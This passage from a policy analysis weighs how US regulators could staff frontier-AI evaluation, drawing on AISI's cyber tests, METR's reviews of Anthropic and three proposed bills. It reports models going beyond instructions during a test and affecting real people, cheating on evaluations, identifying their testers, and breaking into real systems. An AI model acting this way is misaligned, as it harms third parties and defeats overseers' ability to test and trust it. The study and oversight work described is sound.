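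The tests would require computers, as well as staff the office may not have. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the office's plan for obtaining computing power is unclear. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could be a security risk, since the tests may involve sensitive data and dangerous capabilities.

### A test of hacking ability

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, shows what a well-staffed public body can do when a developer cooperates. AISI built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to find out whether a model could break in without human help. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, as they had in AISI's earlier networks.

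*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and SpecterOps, a security firm, took five months to design, build and secure the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The review was a good idea, because breaking in would have meant little if the network had been easier to enter than its designers believed.

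OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its protections against cyber misuse switched off. AISI needed them off because testers can't determine whether a model is able to attack a network if it refuses to try. The institute tested this version between November 10 and 13, a few days before OpenAI launched the model. It also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
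|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. At a 78% success rate, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

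The models were cheap to run. At the median cost per run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. If five engineers earning $150,000 a year had spent the five months building the network, their salaries alone would have exceeded $300,000. An agency therefore needs to budget for engineers to build useful tests as well as for the computing to run them.

The test also had important limits. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice an intruder in the first hour and shut it out. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the error cannot explain the whole result, but only a repeat without the error would show how much it helped. The results also do not reflect what the public can do with these models, since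 the released versions have safeguards.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its top level for cyber capability. That confirmation is useful, but this was an easy case for a voluntary system because OpenAI had already given the models its highest rating and had little to fear from a tester who agreed. A regulator also needs to find models that companies have rated too low, as some banks did with theirs, and those companies have less reason to offer access.

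Good tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed one of the institute's simpler networks, which was small and weakly defended, only in April. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer". Testers can still compare future models by time and cost, but not by success rate if the models always succeed. AISI now has to build a harder test, perhaps with defenders in it.

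### When a test causes harm

Testing a frontier model can pose dangers that testing a credit model does not. In August 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cyber test in which it was asked to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, its usual practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

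The institute has since stopped this practice and changed its security. It also published its own investigation, so the public knows more about this mistake than it usually does about an examiner's mistakes. AISI employs some of the most experienced testers in any government, so an agency with three newly hired specialists would be more likely to make such a mistake and might take longer to notice it.

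Testers also have to watch how a model reaches its answer. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look may get full marks without having the skill being tested. In an earlier experiment, an agent in a closed test environment worked out AISI's name and parts of its recent research history. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently during the test. Testers have to read long records of what the model did to catch either problem, and AISI has written software to help.

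### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's report

Most outside reviewers of frontier AI have had less to work with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explained why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend (misalignment). It rests on eight main claims, including that the models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm if it existed.

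In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relying entirely on the internal version of the company's report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. The first reason will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

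A reviewer with only documents can do quite a lot. The researchers could check whether the evidence justified the company's confidence, identify which of the eight claims mattered most, and compare the internal version with the public one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A government body that relies on a developer's summary of its records cannot check for what the developer missed. Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how serious this problem can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of a model breaking into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment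 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. An outsider who read an honest summary of the first scan before August would have known of only three cases.

Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact METR's October review. The company made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. This makes the review credible, but a veto is still a problem for the system as a whole, because readers would see only favourable reviews if a company blocked the critical ones.

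### More access, but less that METR can publish

The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

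More access led METR to a finding less favorable to Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

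Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. That list is a sensible safeguard because readers can see what is missing. A government agency with its own specialists and legal protection for trade secrets could check the redacted evidence itself.

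Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Anthropic's stated rule that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially does not cover social ties.

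Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners if it dislikes their findings. The comparison is also less reassuring than Amodei may have intended, because Beim found the supervisors inside New York's banks too deferential even though they had legal powers. METR's findings so far do not look deferential. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

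*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes another problem that neither legal power nor better access would solve. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A developer's training may also have taught a model to do well on the available tests without making it safer. AISI could tell whether a model had broken into its network, but METR had to judge whether a model has intentions that nobody has seen it act on. Even six people with full access to the company's systems would have no agreed test for that.

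## Proposed US regulators for frontier AI

METR can use Anthropic's internal systems because the company agreed to it, and AISI and CAISI also depend on developers' cooperation. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give American evaluators a legal right to that access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who would do the evaluations.

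| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced in July, since revised | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | Emergency order | Refuse to approve its release | Block its release or issue an emergency order |

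### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It grew out of a long discussion draft from June, which drew substantial criticism for overriding state rules, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the July bill. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The details here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and may differ in the revision.

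The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. The audit covers only compliance, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion, must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough.

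The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It must report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the government at the same time. Simultaneous delivery is a good rule, but it should cover drafts too, because PwC deleted its warning about Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi before regulators received the final report.

The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits. One puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, and accepts the safeguards. The other puts the chance at 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion, and rejects them. No existing test could show which estimate is right, so the result would depend on which verifier the company hired.

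Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days with a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time with a final one. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the department would need its own specialists at short notice.

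Even if licensing took no time, the first report could arrive two years after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, which would have up to six months to report. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

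Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The administration has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Companies will choose their auditors before Congress has decided what makes an auditor independent. If Congress later requires auditors to be licensed, these firms will probably be the first to apply, and officials may hesitate to reject the only firms with experience.

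The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside frontier AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff use them. Testing before internal use matters because a developer can run an unreleased model on its own computers for months. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for faults the evaluators missed.

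The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors were still asking experts to comment on the wording when they published their outline, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Staff, pay and funding

The sponsors have explained the regulators' powers in much more detail than their staffing. The official summary of the July FRONTIER Act includes no staff numbers, salaries, budget or limits on where officials can work after they leave, and neither does the announcement of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover these subjects for any of the three bills.

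The July FRONTIER text is more specific about the private organisations. Licence applicants would have to describe their testing methods, the qualifications of their staff and any subcontractors they plan to use. The department would write rules requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. An annual auditor and the company it audits could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

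Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the cost of running the register. The department would need other money to license verifiers, read their reports and defend emergency orders. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI's predecessor could spend at most a tenth of that in fiscal 2024. The summary of the July bill does not include this authorisation. Even if Congress restored it, a later Congress could provide less, because an authorisation only permits spending.

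### How many evaluators the government would need

An illustrative calculation gives a rough idea of the staff needed to test every major model. Suppose there are eight developers, each with four major releases a year, and that each release takes ten evaluators six weeks. With 44 working weeks in a year, the government would need

8 × 4 × 10 × 6 / 44 ≈ 44 full-time evaluators

before they investigated any incidents or checked any repairs. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the answer.

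Real figures can replace some of these assumptions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The ECB's reviews of bank models took almost nine people about 14 weeks, and METR's team at Anthropic has six members.

| Assumptions | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 44 |
| Five developers instead of eight | 27 |
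| Five developers, and twice as many models because evaluators also test those for internal use | 55 |
| Eight developers, with teams and visits the size of the ECB's | 92 |
| A permanent team of six at each of eight developers | 48 |

The ECB's figure is probably too high for a routine release, since its teams also traced years of loan records. But the other estimates leave out the time needed to build tests. AISI and a security firm spent five months building the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. If five engineers spent that long on each new test, and the government needed four a year, it would have to hire about ten more people.

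The workload would also exceed the average at times. A staff of 44 could form four teams of ten. If 32 releases came at random times in the year and each review took six weeks, the government would have five or more models to review about 31% of the time. Under the SAFE AI Act, some models might wait for a team. Under the MONITOR Act, private verifiers could face the same queue, and the company would lose sales with each week of delay. Under either act, evaluators would be under pressure to finish early.

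Private verifiers would reduce the government's work but not eliminate it. If all eight developers counted as very large under the July FRONTIER text, the department would receive at least 16 verifiers' reports and eight audit reports each year, and normally 32 summaries of the risks from internal use. If two specialists spent two weeks on each of these 56 documents, the department would need about five full-time people to read them. It would need others to judge licence applications and investigate incidents.

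Salaries for 44 evaluators would total $8.6 million a year at $195,200 each, the 2025 pay cap for most federal employees, or $15 million at $340,000 each, the top of METR's range. The higher total is less than a sixth of what the June draft authorised for CAISI. It could also be covered by charging eight developers about $1.9 million a year each, and all eight have spent at least a billion dollars. The government could easily afford the higher salaries, but Congress would have to exempt the evaluators from the cap.

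### The case for licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble a design that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Each AI company must hire one. The private regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods. The government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

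Supporters argue that legislators cannot write detailed technical rules fast enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private organisations can also pay market salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This incentive is useful because AISI's hardest network lasted far less time than its builders expected.

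States have considered similar designs. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That combination is risky because a developer could pay a lenient certifier for approval and then use that approval as a defense in court.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of very serious harm. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the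 draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The case against them

A ban on payment by results would not make evaluators independent, because an evaluator paid the same fee whatever it finds still wants the company to hire it again. The same incentive probably explains much of the false reporting by pollution auditors in Gujarat.

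The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies at random, it would combine central funding with random assignment, two of the main changes in the Gujarat experiment. The FRONTIER Act could do the same with a few changes, because the department would already license the verifiers and collect a fee from the companies.

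Other critics want the government to decide what counts as safe. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition called these part of "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. Two verifiers could in good faith apply different standards under the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards.

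The Institute for Security and Technology raises a more practical objection to another proposal, which would create a private industry of assessors from scratch. It argues that with only about five frontier labs, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself. The staffing estimate of 27 to 55 people supports this, since it is far below the thousands of assessors needed in a country with thousands of device makers. The institute also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. That applies whether CAISI tests the models or checks someone else's tests.

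### Evaluators inside companies and resident bank examiners

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would resemble the examiners who work inside large banks. They could watch a company develop a model, talk to its engineers and see problems that don't appear in reports. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this access would be valuable, since METR's assessment became less favourable to the company after it gained more access. Unlike METR, government evaluators would not need the company's permission to stay.

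Beim's interviews suggest that the main danger is resident examiners starting to defer to the people they see every day. The Federal Reserve responded by moving examiners to another institution after three to five years. Rotation at that pace would be too slow for frontier AI. If a company released four models a year, an evaluator there would assess 12 in three years and might know little about how other companies' models had changed.

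Rotating evaluators between companies every six months would help them make comparisons, but they would carry trade secrets between competitors. Companies would probably respond by limiting what evaluators could see. It might be better to leave most of each team in place and have a few specialists at headquarters repeat some of the team's tests at every company.

Evaluators' future employment is also a bigger problem than bank examiners' because there are so few frontier developers. A bank examiner can find work at hundreds of banks, while an evaluator may have only five to eight obvious private employers and would be evaluating one of them. Barring evaluators from working anywhere in the industry for a year after they leave would deter good applicants unless the government paid them for that year. If ten of the 44 evaluators left each year and the government paid each of them $195,200, this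 would cost about $2 million a year.

Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. California lawmakers also want to station independent auditors in the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). If those auditors worked for private firms paid by the companies, they would face the same daily pressure as resident examiners and would also risk losing a client.

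### Approval before release and device review

The MONITOR Act would give the government a power over models similar to the FDA's power over medical devices. A company that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong reason to answer questions and fix problems. An official with doubts could ask for more evidence, whereas one issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to be ready to prove imminent danger. This difference could determine whether the government acts on risks that nobody knows how to measure well.

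The FDA met its main deadlines in 2025 but did not publish any measure of whether its reviews were still as good. A frontier AI regulator that reported only its speed would have the same weakness.

Medical device review is also much too slow to copy for frontier AI. The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a developer that releases a model every three months would have the next one ready before the government approved the previous one. With 32 releases a year, the government would have about 14 models under review at any time.

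The more serious problem with the comparison is that a frontier model has no single task to test. The CT program described earlier only looks for bleeds, so a reviewer can count how many it finds. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and attack a computer network, and its users will find uses that nobody tested. A reviewer also can't wait for evidence from hospitals, because the harm Congress wants to prevent might happen only once.

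Approval could also go out of date without any change to the model, since some models did better in AISI's simulated cyberattacks when they had more computing power. The government would have to decide whether to approve a model for a particular computing budget and set of tools, or to require a new application when either expanded. The July FRONTIER text leaves a similar question to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to define a "substantial modification". If the definition is too broad, companies will need a new assessment for every small update, but if it is too narrow, a company could gradually add dangerous abilities to an approved model.

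### Private verifiers and notified bodies

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would resemble Europe's notified bodies, since the government would license them and each company would choose its own. The July text has some better safeguards. The government would receive every assessment report, and verifiers would have to state any limits on their access. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved inadequate safeguards. GAO would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

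But the threat of losing a licence works only if someone finds out that a verifier was wrong. Hospitals use medical devices every day, so many faults eventually become visible. A catastrophe from a frontier model should be rare even if its safeguards are poor. If weak safeguards created a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would be a 95% chance of no disaster in five years. The verifier would look successful, and the department would learn of the mistake from "real-world outcomes" too late. The department could find the mistake earlier by testing some of the models itself, but that again requires technical staff.

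Having so few developers also makes each client much more important to a verifier. European notified bodies average about 280 clients each, judging by their staff numbers, so losing one seldom matters much. If three verifiers shared six AI companies equally, each would have only two clients and would be reluctant to write a critical report that might drive one away.

Only a few organisations can currently evaluate frontier models, so if the government withdrew one verifier's licence, that verifier's clients could have nobody qualified to assess their models. Officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. They could enforce the rules more confidently if CAISI had enough evaluators to take over the assessments until the companies found another verifier.
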